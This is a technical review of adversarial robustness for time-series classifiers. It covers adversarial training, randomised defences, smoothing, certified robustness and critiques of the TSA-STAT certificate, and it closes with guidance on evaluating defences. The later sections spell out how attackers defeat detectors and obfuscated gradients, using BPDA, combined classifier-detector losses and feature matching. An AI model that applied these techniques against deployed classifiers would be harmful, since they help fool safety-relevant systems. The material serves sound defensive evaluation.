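Adversarial training with 40 PGD steps needs 40 extra gradient computations for each weight update. On the UCR archive, Han found that adversarial training took 22 times as long as ordinary training for InceptionTime and 38 times as long for ResNet18.

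Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered data. Suppose each series has 400 points of independent noise with standard deviation 1, centred on +0.075 for one class and −0.075 for the other. The mean of a series then has a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05, and a classifier that checks whether the mean is above zero is right 93% of the time. An attacker who can change each point by up to 0.1 can shift every point toward the other class, which reduces the accuracy to 31%. Training can't fix this, because shifts of 0.075 are enough to make the two classes identical. Adversarial training would therefore push a network to ignore the mean and rely on a larger difference between the classes, even if that difference is less reliable on unaltered data.

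In Han's experiments, clean accuracy fell slightly, from 82.3% to 80.7% for InceptionTime and from 80.7% to 80.0% for ResNet18. Robust accuracy rose by 5 to 12 percentage points for InceptionTime, depending on the attack, and by 14 to 15 points for ResNet18.

Adversarial training may work better than these gains suggest. Han's test attacks took 1,000 steps of 0.0005, more than enough to reach the budget of 0.1. The training attacks took only 40 steps, and Han doesn't give their step size. If it was also 0.0005, they moved each point by only about 0.02, so the network was trained against a fifth of the test budget.

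The defender must also choose which perturbations to train against. In 2022 Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa proposed RO-TS (robust training for time series), which measures the size of a perturbation with a global alignment kernel instead of a norm. This kernel compares two series across all the ways of stretching one to fit the other, so it tolerates small delays, as dynamic time warping does. Adversarial training on TSA-STAT series limits perturbations with bounds on summary statistics.

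### Fine-tuning at CERN

Adversarial training can start from a network that is already trained. The CERN researchers took their finished network, which classifies beam-loss signals, and continued training it on PGD perturbations that followed their model of sensor noise. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* reports that this raised robust accuracy by up to 18.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 47%.

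| Noise limit, shared + separate (standard deviations) | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 + 0.01 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.10 + 0.02 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.20 + 0.04 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 18.6 |

Robust accuracy here means the share of windows whose predicted label stayed the same under PGD, whether or not that label was right. The largest gain came at twice the noise level the researchers consider a cautious upper limit for their sensors. At that upper limit, the gain was 6.8 percentage points, or about 20 of the 296 test windows.

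After fine-tuning, accuracy on unaltered windows rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of one window. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did no harm, but not that it helped. The researchers suggest that the perturbed series acted as extra training data, which is plausible with only 1,689 labelled examples. They also found that fine-tuning worked better than full adversarial training, but they give no figures.

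The test used PGD, the same attack as the fine-tuning, so the network's resistance to other attacks is unknown.

### Training with random changes

Han's alternative to adversarial training takes much less computation. An extra layer randomly changes or smooths each series before it reaches the network, in both training and use. The table shows five versions, tested with InceptionTime.

| Method | Change to the series | Extra training time (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
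|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 82.3 |
| Jitter | Adds noise of up to ±1 to about three-quarters of the points | 7.0 | 77.3 |
| RandomZero | Sets about half the points to zero | 6.0 | 77.9 |
| SegmentZero | Sets short segments to zero, up to a quarter of the series | 14.07 | 75.2 |
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 7.1 | 75.9 |
| Smoothing | Averages neighbouring points with a 10-point bell-shaped filter | 13.4 | 81.3 |

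The paper's claim of at most 14.07% extra computation applies to these single methods, of which SegmentZero adds the most. Han reports robust accuracy only for two combinations of them. Shuffle Defence uses one network and randomly picks one of the five changes, or none, each time. Average Defence trains six separate networks, one for each change and one without any, and averages their outputs. Training all six takes about 6.5 times as long as training one undefended network, but less than a third as long as adversarial training.

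Han also tested defensive distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the softened class probabilities of the first. The table gives InceptionTime's accuracy on unaltered series and under five of the six attacks.

| Defence | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | BIM (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini-Wagner (%) | SWAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 48.6 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 44.6 | 46.3 |
| Adversarial training | 80.7 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
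| Distillation | 80.8 | 48.0 | 48.3 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| Shuffle Defence | 62.1 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Average Defence | 83.9 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 57.2 | 58.1 |

Average Defence beat adversarial training against every attack except BIM, and it was the only defence that raised clean accuracy. However, adversarial training's results against BIM and PGD differ by 3.9 points, even though the two attacks are almost the same in this set-up. Two of Average Defence's five leads, those against PGD and GM, are smaller than that difference.

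An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so each defence's lowest accuracy under attack matters most. That is 54.3% for Average Defence and 50.9% for adversarial training. Both are about 30 points below the same defence's clean accuracy, so Average Defence leads because its clean accuracy is higher. On ResNet18, Average Defence again had the higher robust accuracy because its clean accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 80.0% for adversarial training. Five of the six attacks lowered Average Defence's accuracy by more points than the adversarially trained network's.

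Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy even without a defence. Testing an average of six undefended networks would show how much of the benefit comes from the random changes, but Han didn't do this.

Training on random noise should give some protection, but less than the size of the noise suggests. In the earlier linear example, an attack with a budget of 0.1 moves the score by 0.5, while Gaussian noise three times as large typically moves it by 0.15. A network can learn to tolerate that noise and still be fooled by a smaller perturbation whose changes all move the score in the same direction.

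### Did the attacks allow for the randomness?

A random defence gives the attacker a different gradient on every pass. RandomZero erases about half the points each time, and erased points have a gradient of zero, so a single FGSM step doesn't change them. An informed attacker would average the gradient over many passes, a technique called expectation over transformation. After 20 passes, the chance that a given point was erased every time is about one in a million.

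Han doesn't describe averaging gradients over the layer's random choices. The iterative attacks do some of this averaging if the layer makes a new random choice at each of their 1,000 steps, but FGSM uses only one. Han's theoretical argument for the defence also depends on the attacker using a gradient from one random choice against a network that is making another, and averaging removes most of that mismatch. The robust accuracies for Shuffle Defence and Average Defence are therefore probably too high, though nobody has measured by how much. FSU, which randomises feature statistics inside an image network, also looked strong against some attacks but made almost no difference against AutoAttack.

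The distillation results also suggest that some attacks were weak. A well-tuned iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a single gradient step within the same budget. But the distilled network kept 57.1% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner, which is iterative, and 48.0% under FGSM, which takes one step. Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation on images, so the higher accuracy under their attack probably reflects the settings Han used for it.

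### What filtering and renormalisation leave behind

Smoothing cost the least clean accuracy of Han's five methods, and it removes exactly the sawtooth patterns that gradient attacks tend to produce. Take a filter that replaces each point with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A perturbation of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 becomes zero everywhere except at the ends. Slower waves survive:

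| Length of one wave (time steps) | Share of its height that remains (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 98 |

An attacker who knows about the filter can evade it by putting the perturbation into slow waves. Because a smoothing filter has a simple gradient, an attack that computes its gradient through the filter finds those waves automatically. The attack by Li and colleagues worked this way, which helps explain why the smoothing layer lowered the attack's success rate by only four percentage points.

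Stronger smoothing would remove slower waves, but it would also start to remove the signal. The dissertation *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models* tested which frequencies matter in attacks on heart and brain recordings. Heart classifiers became significantly more robust when the attacker couldn't alter the 5–20 Hz band. That band contains the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, so a filter can't remove it without damaging information needed for diagnosis. Even when the attack's frequencies were strictly limited, brain-recording classifiers stayed highly sensitive to changes in the delta band, the slowest brain waves, which a smoothing filter lets through.

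Renormalisation has a narrower effect than filtering because it cancels only changes in overall level and scale. It can even enlarge an attack on a quiet recording. If the recording has a standard deviation of 0.05 in its original units, a perturbation of 0.02 becomes about 0.4 after normalisation, four times the usual limit in archive experiments. An attacker who can add a fixed amount of disturbance at the sensor should therefore prefer quiet recordings. The CERN researchers avoid this in their tests by setting each channel's limit in proportion to its standard deviation.

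### Are classifiers built on summary features harder to fool?

In 2019 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggested that older classifiers, such as nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping, might resist attacks better than neural networks. But Karim and colleagues fooled that classifier the same year by attacking a copy of it, so its lack of a useful gradient didn't protect it. Classifiers built on summary features may be vulnerable in the same way, because many of those features have no useful gradient either.

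*MINIROCKET* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2020), for example, introduces a faster version of ROCKET, which applies thousands of random filters to a series. Middlehurst and colleagues explain that MiniROCKET no longer uses each filter's maximum output as a feature, only the share of outputs that are positive. If a filter's outputs are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the share is 2/3. Changing any one of them by 0.05 leaves the share at 2/3, so the gradient is zero and an exact FGSM step would leave the series unchanged.

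Small changes to the input can shift MiniROCKET's filter outputs enough to matter. Each filter has nine weights, six equal to −1 and three equal to 2. Changing every point by 0.1, up or down to match the sign of its weight, can move one filter output by 0.1 × (6 × 1 + 3 × 2) = 1.2. Because the weights sum to zero, the outputs on a flat stretch are close to zero, and a small sawtooth can push many of them across the threshold. The attacker can't do this for every filter at once, because the filters overlap and need different changes.

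Gu and colleagues attacked MiniROCKET directly, along with InceptionTime and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). The table averages their success rates over three datasets.

| Attack | TCN (%) | InceptionTime (%) | MiniROCKET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.0 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| SFAttack | 83.1 | 82.5 | 83.7 |

MiniROCKET was no harder to fool than the neural networks. Gu and colleagues don't explain how their attacks worked despite the zero gradient. The altered series differed substantially from the originals, so the attacks must have used some approximation, such as a smooth curve in place of the sharp threshold. The reported success rates also include series that the classifier got wrong before the attack, and Gu and colleagues don't report clean accuracy. On Phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds with 39 classes, such errors could account for much of the success rate.

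An attacker can also work without gradients by using HopSkipJump, which needs only predicted labels, or by reusing perturbations made for another model. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, found that perturbations usually carried over between machine-learning systems for movement data when any wrong label counted as a success. Targeted attacks carried over between 0% and 80% of the time. Transfer fell sharply as the two systems' data became less alike.

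Real robustness comes from features that an attack can't change much. The time series forest has some, because a budget of 0.1 keeps every interval's mean and standard deviation within 0.1 of its original value. If a decision tree tests whether an interval's mean is above 0.4, an attack can change the result when the original mean is 0.45 but not when it is 0.7. The forest is robust on a given series if enough of its trees depend on values that are far from their thresholds, whether or not the attacker has a gradient.

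The features in catch22 are more mixed in their robustness. One is the longest run of values above the mean. If 60 points in a row lie 0.05 above the mean, lowering one point in the middle by 0.1 cuts the longest run roughly in half. MultiROCKET, an extension of MiniROCKET, uses a similar feature, the longest run of positive filter outputs. *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition (2026)* also found that families of features respond very differently to random noise, sensor rotation and time shifts, though it didn't test deliberate attacks.

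No published study appears to have attacked catch22 classifiers or interval forests directly. A fair test would use attacks that need only the classifier's predicted labels and would report how far each feature moved relative to the classifier's thresholds.

### Self-supervised encoders

A self-supervised encoder learns to turn a series into a list of numbers without using class labels. A simpler classifier then learns the classes from those numbers. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Kroll (2025) compared three such encoders on the 128 UCR datasets, with a support vector machine as the classifier and an attack budget of 0.1. Kroll ran each attack only once on each dataset.

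TS2Vec learns to represent the same moment similarly in differently cropped and masked copies of a series. TS-TCC also compares altered copies and learns to predict what comes next. Series2Vec learns to reproduce the measured similarity between pairs of series. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed.

| Attack | TS2Vec | TS-TCC | Series2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
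| BIM | 5.7 | 5.4 | 15.9 |
| PGD | 5.5 | 13.5 | 20.5 |
| PGD on a substitute model (strongest of three) | 6.1 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| One perturbation for all series, found by evolutionary search | 5.5 | 7.3 | 21.6 |

Kroll concludes that TS2Vec is the most robust and credits its training method. But Kroll doesn't test TS2Vec with parts of that method removed, and the results suggest that misleading gradients may have weakened the attacks. PGD should clearly beat FGSM, as it did on Series2Vec, but on TS2Vec it did slightly worse. The substitute models were trained on only 15% of the original training data, yet perturbations made on them did a little more damage to TS2Vec and TS-TCC than PGD with the encoders' own gradients. Kroll suspects misleading gradients in TS-TCC but not in TS2Vec.

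All five attacks had nearly the same effect on TS2Vec. This would also happen if they were acting as little more than random noise, and the thesis has no random-noise control to rule that out.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. PGD did not reduce TS2Vec's accuracy on ItalyPowerDemand, which also resisted attacks in 2019, but cut it from 75% to 43% on ChlorineConcentration.

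Li and colleagues attacked TS2Vec on the same archive a year earlier and found it much weaker. It misclassified 51% of series after their PGD attack and 65% after SWAP, while Kroll's figures imply that it misclassified only about 30% after PGD. The two studies may have used different attack budgets and classifiers, but the gap is large enough that TS2Vec's apparent robustness needs testing with stronger attacks before anyone relies on it.

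## What does a robustness certificate over statistics guarantee?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes a classifier's prediction for a given series. In the CERN tests, PGD failed to change the labels of 79.4% of the windows, but this doesn't prove that those windows are robust, because a better attack might have changed some of their labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* considers a live signal, where successive windows overlap and an attacker who has fooled the network once tries to keep it fooled by altering only the newest sample. Ruling this out generally requires a proof that covers every allowed value of that sample.

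### Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs are slow for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead build a second classifier that is easier to analyse. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the series, runs the original network f on each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

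R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change g's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

A perturbation shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two labels and the perturbation shifts the copies straight towards it. A shift of 0.64, or 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, then lowers p_A from 0.9 to 0.5. With any other boundary, a shift of this size lowers p_A by no more than that.

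The guarantee covers g, not the original network f. f may still change its label on a series very close to x, so someone who deploys f alone gets no protection. Deploying g requires running f many times for each prediction, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies as the method's main weakness.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, so the certified radius can't exceed about 2.5σ.

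### Radii and costs on time series

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing on six UCR datasets in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*. Their own method is designed to raise p_A without training several networks. They train one network on noisy series with about a tenth of the points set to zero. For each prediction, they make 1,000 noisy copies of the series, apply five fixed masks of this kind to each copy, average the five outputs, and take a vote over the copies.

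Averaging makes the top class's lead over its rival less variable. If the lead averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, it is positive 84% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.7 raises this to 92%, and the certified radius grows from σ to 1.43σ.

The table shows average radii for InceptionTime with σ = 0.4 and masks that hide continuous stretches. The last column is the masked network's radius divided by √T, which is the largest amount by which every point can change at once without exceeding that radius.

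| Dataset | Points | Radius, no masks | Accuracy (%) | Radius, masks | Accuracy (%) | Change per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 166 | 0.243 | 59.5 | 0.540 | 60.4 | 0.04 |
| SyntheticControl | 60 | 0.902 | 99.7 | 0.776 | 91.0 | 0.10 |
| CBF | 128 | 0.979 | 100.0 | 0.979 | 100.0 | 0.09 |
| CricketX | 300 | 0.814 | 83.1 | 0.874 | 81.5 | 0.05 |

The masks more than doubled the radius on ChlorineConcentration but made results worse on SyntheticControl. They barely helped on CBF because 0.979 is already close to the limit of 2.5σ. The average radius reaches the usual budget of 0.1 only on SyntheticControl.

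Training with masks took about a fifth as long as training five separate networks. Prediction takes no less computation, since both methods need 5,000 network passes per series. The masks lowered the accuracy of LSTM-FCN, a partly recurrent network, on CricketX from 72.6% to 67.2%. Dong and colleagues attribute its poor results to recurrent networks' sensitivity to missing values.

A large radius can be a bad sign, because a classifier that always gives the same label has an unlimited radius. On ChlorineConcentration, raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 increased the unmasked InceptionTime's average radius from 0.144 to 3.228 but cut its accuracy from 82.1% to 54.8%. At σ = 1.6, every network and method had an accuracy between 53.7% and 55.1%, as one would expect if they gave nearly every series the most common label.

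### How TSA-STAT's certificate works

Belkhouja and Doppa wanted a certificate that limits changes in statistics, starting with the mean. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a test shift μ_P, with one value per channel, and a covariance matrix Σ, which sets the size of the noise and how the channels vary together.
2. Add noise from N(μ_P, Σ) to thousands of copies of the series, and noise from N(0, Σ) to as many others.
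3. Record how often the network gives each label in the two groups.
4. If the most common labels differ, decline to certify. If every copy in the shifted group gets the same label, return the largest value in μ_P as the bound.
5. Otherwise, calculate the bound from Theorem 2.

Theorem 2 uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For label probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the definition in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) becomes

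D_α = ln( Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

The order α is a number the user can choose. If the two groups have different top labels, their divergence must be at least

B_α = −ln( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 · [½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α)) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest label probabilities in the shifted group. Running a classifier on the noisy series can't make the groups more different than the two noises already were. So if the divergence between the noises is below B_α, both groups have the same top label.

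Belkhouja and Doppa bound the divergence between the noises by (α/2) m² S, where m is the largest shift in any channel and S is the sum of all the entries of Σ. This gives Theorem 2:

m² ≤ max over α of 2B_α / (αS).

### Keeping the mean doesn't keep the label

The paper goes beyond the theorem by stating that if the bound is δ, the network gives the same label to any altered series whose mean stays within δ of the original's in every channel.

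A useful classifier can't give the same label to every series whose mean is within δ of the original's. Every z-normalised series has mean zero, so a certificate for one normalised heartbeat would mean the network gives every other normalised series of that length the same label. The linear classifier with 50 positive and 50 negative weights is also a counterexample, because FGSM flips its label without changing the mean. A TSA-STAT attack that succeeds while keeping the mean within δ would disprove the claim too.

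Adding more statistics doesn't solve the problem. Shuffling a series changes none of the five summary statistics, so a certificate over all of them, even with δ = 0, would require the same label for every possible ordering, which only a classifier that ignores order could satisfy.

The theorem covers a much smaller set of changes. Shifting the mean of the noise is equivalent to adding a constant to each channel, which changes the level of the series but not its shape. The theorem also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, because the guarantee is based on the most common labels under noise.

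Lemma 2 is meant to extend the bound on the mean to the other statistics. For skewness, the proof in Appendix A keeps the series values fixed and replaces the mean in the formula with δ. For the series 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and δ = 0.5, this gives a bound of 10.6. But adding 0.5 to every value leaves the skewness at zero, because the mean also rises by 0.5. A constant offset doesn't change the standard deviation or kurtosis either, so a certificate for offsets doesn't protect against attacks that change these statistics.

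### What remains after correcting the formula

The bound on offsets is also wrong as printed. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) gives the divergence as (α/2) μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where μ is the difference between their means. Belkhouja and Doppa use Σ instead of Σ⁻¹, which reverses the effect of noise. More noise hides a shift better, so for the same label probabilities the certified shift should grow with noise, but in the printed formula it shrinks. The table shows the difference for a single channel with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, treating the noise as one random offset for the whole series.

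| Noise variance | Bound as printed | Bound with the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.06 |

The bound also omits the length of the series, T. If the algorithm draws new noise at every time step, a shift adds to the divergence at all T steps, so the divergence is T times as large and the correct bound is √T times smaller. For a series of 200 points, that is a factor of about 14. Another error arises when the noise in two channels is negatively correlated, because the negative entries of Σ reduce S even though shifts in opposite directions make the true sum larger.

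With these corrections and independent noise, the theorem guarantees that a small enough constant offset won't change the smoothed classifier's label. Ordinary randomised smoothing already guarantees this. For one channel of 166 points, the radius of 0.64 calculated earlier covers an offset of 0.64/√166 ≈ 0.05, along with every other perturbation of the same Euclidean size.

### The certified accuracies on WISDM and HAPT

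On WISDM, Belkhouja and Doppa report a certified accuracy of 83% at δ = 0 and a bound of at least 1 for about 28% of the test series. They used a test shift of 0.01 and noise with a variance of 0.1. The 28% figure depends on the faulty formula, but the 83% figure doesn't, because certified accuracy at δ = 0 measures only how well the network classifies noisy series. For three independent channels with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the printed formula gives a bound of 1.9, but using the inverse and new noise at each of the 200 steps reduces it to 0.013.

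The algorithm also returns a bound of only 0.01, the test shift, when every shifted copy of a series gets the same label, even though such series are the most stable. If it was run as printed, every series in the 28% with bounds of at least 1 therefore had some noisy copies that changed label.

On HAPT, adversarial training with TSA-STAT series raised certified accuracy by 20% at δ = 0 and by 10% at δ = 1. The first gain suggests that training made the network better at classifying noisy series. The second relies on the printed bound. Certified accuracy also fell faster with δ when Belkhouja and Doppa used more noise. The missing inverse alone would produce this pattern, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that the networks were unstable under noise. Belkhouja and Doppa also used the measured label frequencies without a confidence interval, so sampling error could inflate the bounds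 further.

### A certificate that allows for time warping

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) converts a Euclidean radius r into a limit on the dynamic time warping distance. The method protects anomaly detectors, which label a window of data as normal or abnormal. The paper leaves classification for future work.

For each point, let Δₜ be the largest difference between xₜ and any value up to four steps away. If M is the largest Δₜ and W = √(Σ Δₜ²), the certified warping distance is

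e = √(M² + r² − W²) − M,

or zero if r is no larger than W. A flat series keeps its full Euclidean radius. But if each value in a 50-point series differs by 0.1 from another value within four steps, W is 0.71, and a Euclidean radius of 0.64 gives no warping certificate at all.

The formula appears to certify too large a distance. Suppose a series of 50 points alternates between 0 and 0.05, with r = 0.64. The formula certifies a warping distance of 0.49. A second series that alternates between 0.091 and −0.041 is just outside the Euclidean radius, so nothing guarantees its label. But aligning the two series one step apart gives a warping distance of 0.31, which is within the certified 0.49. Certifying r − W instead, which is 0.29 here, would be safe.

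Liu and colleagues report mean certified distances from 0.011 to 0.351 across eight datasets and three detectors, using noise of σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies per window. These distances may be too high for the same reason. The largest share of windows with a nonzero certificate, 99.86%, came from a detector on credit card data that was very stable but almost useless after smoothing, with its F1 score down from 0.192 to 0.003.

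### When the network sees only statistics

A certificate over statistics can work if those statistics are the network's only input. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a system that detects faults in the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. It estimates friction from time series of wheel speed and torque, then summarises the jumps in friction as histograms. Two small networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, classify the histograms.

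At this size, the verification program Marabou can check every histogram within given limits, without sampling. Longuet and colleagues proved, for instance, that one network always outputs the mildest level of a fault they call C if each bar of the histogram stays below a set height and the sum of each bar's height times its position is between 1.32 and 1.83. The order of the measurements doesn't matter, because any two series with the same histogram give the network the same input. The limits excluded 11% of the correctly classified examples at that level. The researchers found no workable limits for the middle level of fault C or for any class of the other fault, D.

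The proof doesn't cover the step from measurements to histogram, where an attacker would interfere. To estimate the effect of noise or sensor drift on a series, the researchers altered it 10 times and checked every histogram whose bars fell between the lowest and highest heights they observed. An attacker could choose a perturbation that produces a histogram outside that range, where the proof wouldn't apply.

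## How should a feature-based defence be tested?

Few feature-based defences come with a valid proof of robustness, so the evidence for most of them is that attacks fail. A failed attack may mean that the defence works or only that the attack was weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of almost all of them had already tried attacks adapted to the defence. Using only well-known techniques, Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

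Most of this experience comes from images. The same procedure works for time series, with some additions for normalisation and for claims about statistics.

### State what the attacker knows and may change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has to train a copy on other data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has both the classifier and the detector, including all their settings.

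A test should include an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defence, because methods rarely stay secret. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A detector that draws new window lengths at random for each series could meet both conditions. A fixed alarm threshold doesn't, because an attacker can find it by gradually strengthening a perturbation until the alarm sounds.

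"Black-box" is too vague a description of what the attacker knows, as the case of *GENADA* showed. It is clearer to list what the attacker has, such as the weights, the training data, or a number of queries that return labels or probabilities.

Giving the attack budget in standard deviations, and stating whether the attacker acts before or after normalisation, makes results comparable. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* sets the budget at 0.1 of each series' range, while most archive studies use 0.1 on normalised data, which is 0.1 standard deviations. A tenth of the range is about 0.28 standard deviations for a sine wave and about 0.6 for 500 independent values from a bell curve. A single spike can also raise the range, and with it the budget for every other point.

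A testable claim might be that the system keeps 70% accuracy when an attacker who knows the classifier and the detector changes each point, before normalisation, by at most 0.1 standard deviations. An attack that makes larger changes, as TSA-STAT can, doesn't refute this claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

### Choose the series and run strong attacks

The attack success rate should count only series that the classifier labelled correctly and the detector, if there is one, accepted before the attack. Series that fail either condition are errors the system makes without an attacker, so they should count against its clean accuracy. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean series and a detector independently flags 10% of them, the system gives a correct answer for only 81%.

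The next step is to run standard attacks until more computation no longer improves them. Tramèr and colleagues show how much this matters with a defence that combines several image networks. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy under attack. The table shows how that accuracy changed as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack, keeping each earlier change.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left (%) |
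|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0 |

The budget was the same throughout. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises.

Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone, and note that BIM and PGD are too similar to count as separate tests. A better set would include PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, and perturbations transferred from another model. The Carlini-Wagner attack should also be run with several confidence margins. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a detector based on distances between an input and its neighbours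 missed attacks with a large margin, even though the attacker made no attempt to evade it.

Evaluators should combine the results of different attacks series by series. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on series 1 to 50 out of 100, and another on series 31 to 80. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80%.

### When a missing gradient hides a weakness

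Features based on counts or thresholds, such as sample entropy and MiniROCKET's features, usually have no gradient for PGD to follow. Larger changes to the input can still alter them, so the classifier or detector may be just as vulnerable as before.

Athalye and colleagues call this kind of problem "obfuscated gradients". They found it in seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers' own attack left it with 50% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to zero with the same budget.

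An attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) when a step in the defence has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real system to get its output, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Using the approximation for the output as well has been much less effective, because the attack then targets the approximated system instead of the real one.

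An attacker could treat sample entropy in the same way. Two stretches match if their distance d is below a tolerance r, so each pair counts as 1 or 0. For the gradient, the attacker can replace this with

1 / (1 + exp((d − r) / s)),

where s sets the smoothness. With r = 0.2 and s = 0.02, a pair at distance 0.19 counts as 0.62, and moving it to 0.20 lowers this to 0.50. The exact count barely registers such small moves, but the smooth version tells the attacker which pairs are close to the tolerance and how to move them across it.

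Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading the attack:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients beats one that has them.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds successful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Some of these signs have appeared in tests on undefended time-series networks, where FGSM beat BIM in one case and BlackTreeS beat PGD. Those networks had no defence, so the same pattern in a test of a defence is weak evidence of robustness. The absence of all five signs also doesn't prove that an attack is strong.

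### Attack the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who knows about a detector needs a perturbation that fools the classifier without raising the alarm. Carlini and Wagner combine the two models into a single classifier with one extra class, "attacked". If Z_max is the highest logit among the ordinary classes and D is the detector's score, positive when it raises the alarm, the logit of the extra class is

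(D + 1) · Z_max.

Suppose the highest ordinary logit, Z_max, is 4. If D = 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 6, so the combined model assigns the input to that class. If D = −0.5, the extra class has a logit of 2, so the model assigns the input to an ordinary class. As long as Z_max is positive, any input that the combined model assigns to an ordinary class has also passed the detector. The attacker can then use the standard Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined model.

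The combined attack succeeded every time against a detector for handwritten digits that had caught 98% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. The average Euclidean size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

An attack that minimises the sum of the classifier's and detector's losses can favour a series that the detector catches. Let m be the classifier's margin for the correct class and D the detector's score, so the attacker needs both to be negative. A series with m = −5 and D = 4 has a sum of −1, which is lower than the −0.6 of a series with m = −0.5 and D = −0.1, but only the second series fools both models. Minimising max(0, m) + max(0, D) instead fixes this, because the first series then scores 4 and the second 0. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent when higher values always mean a stronger attack (or lower values, when the attacker minimises it). They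 found that several published tests used inconsistent losses.

An attacker can also match the features of a clean input. The attacker picks a clean series from another class and alters the target series until the network's activations at some inner layer resemble those of the clean one. A detector that uses those activations then receives values typical of an ordinary series of the wrong class. If the detector computes features from the series itself, the attacker would have to match those too.

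Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's recurrence-plot detector looks open to a joint attack. Nearly every step, including the neighbourhood minimum and maximum and the smooth boundary around the clean series, has a usable gradient almost everywhere.

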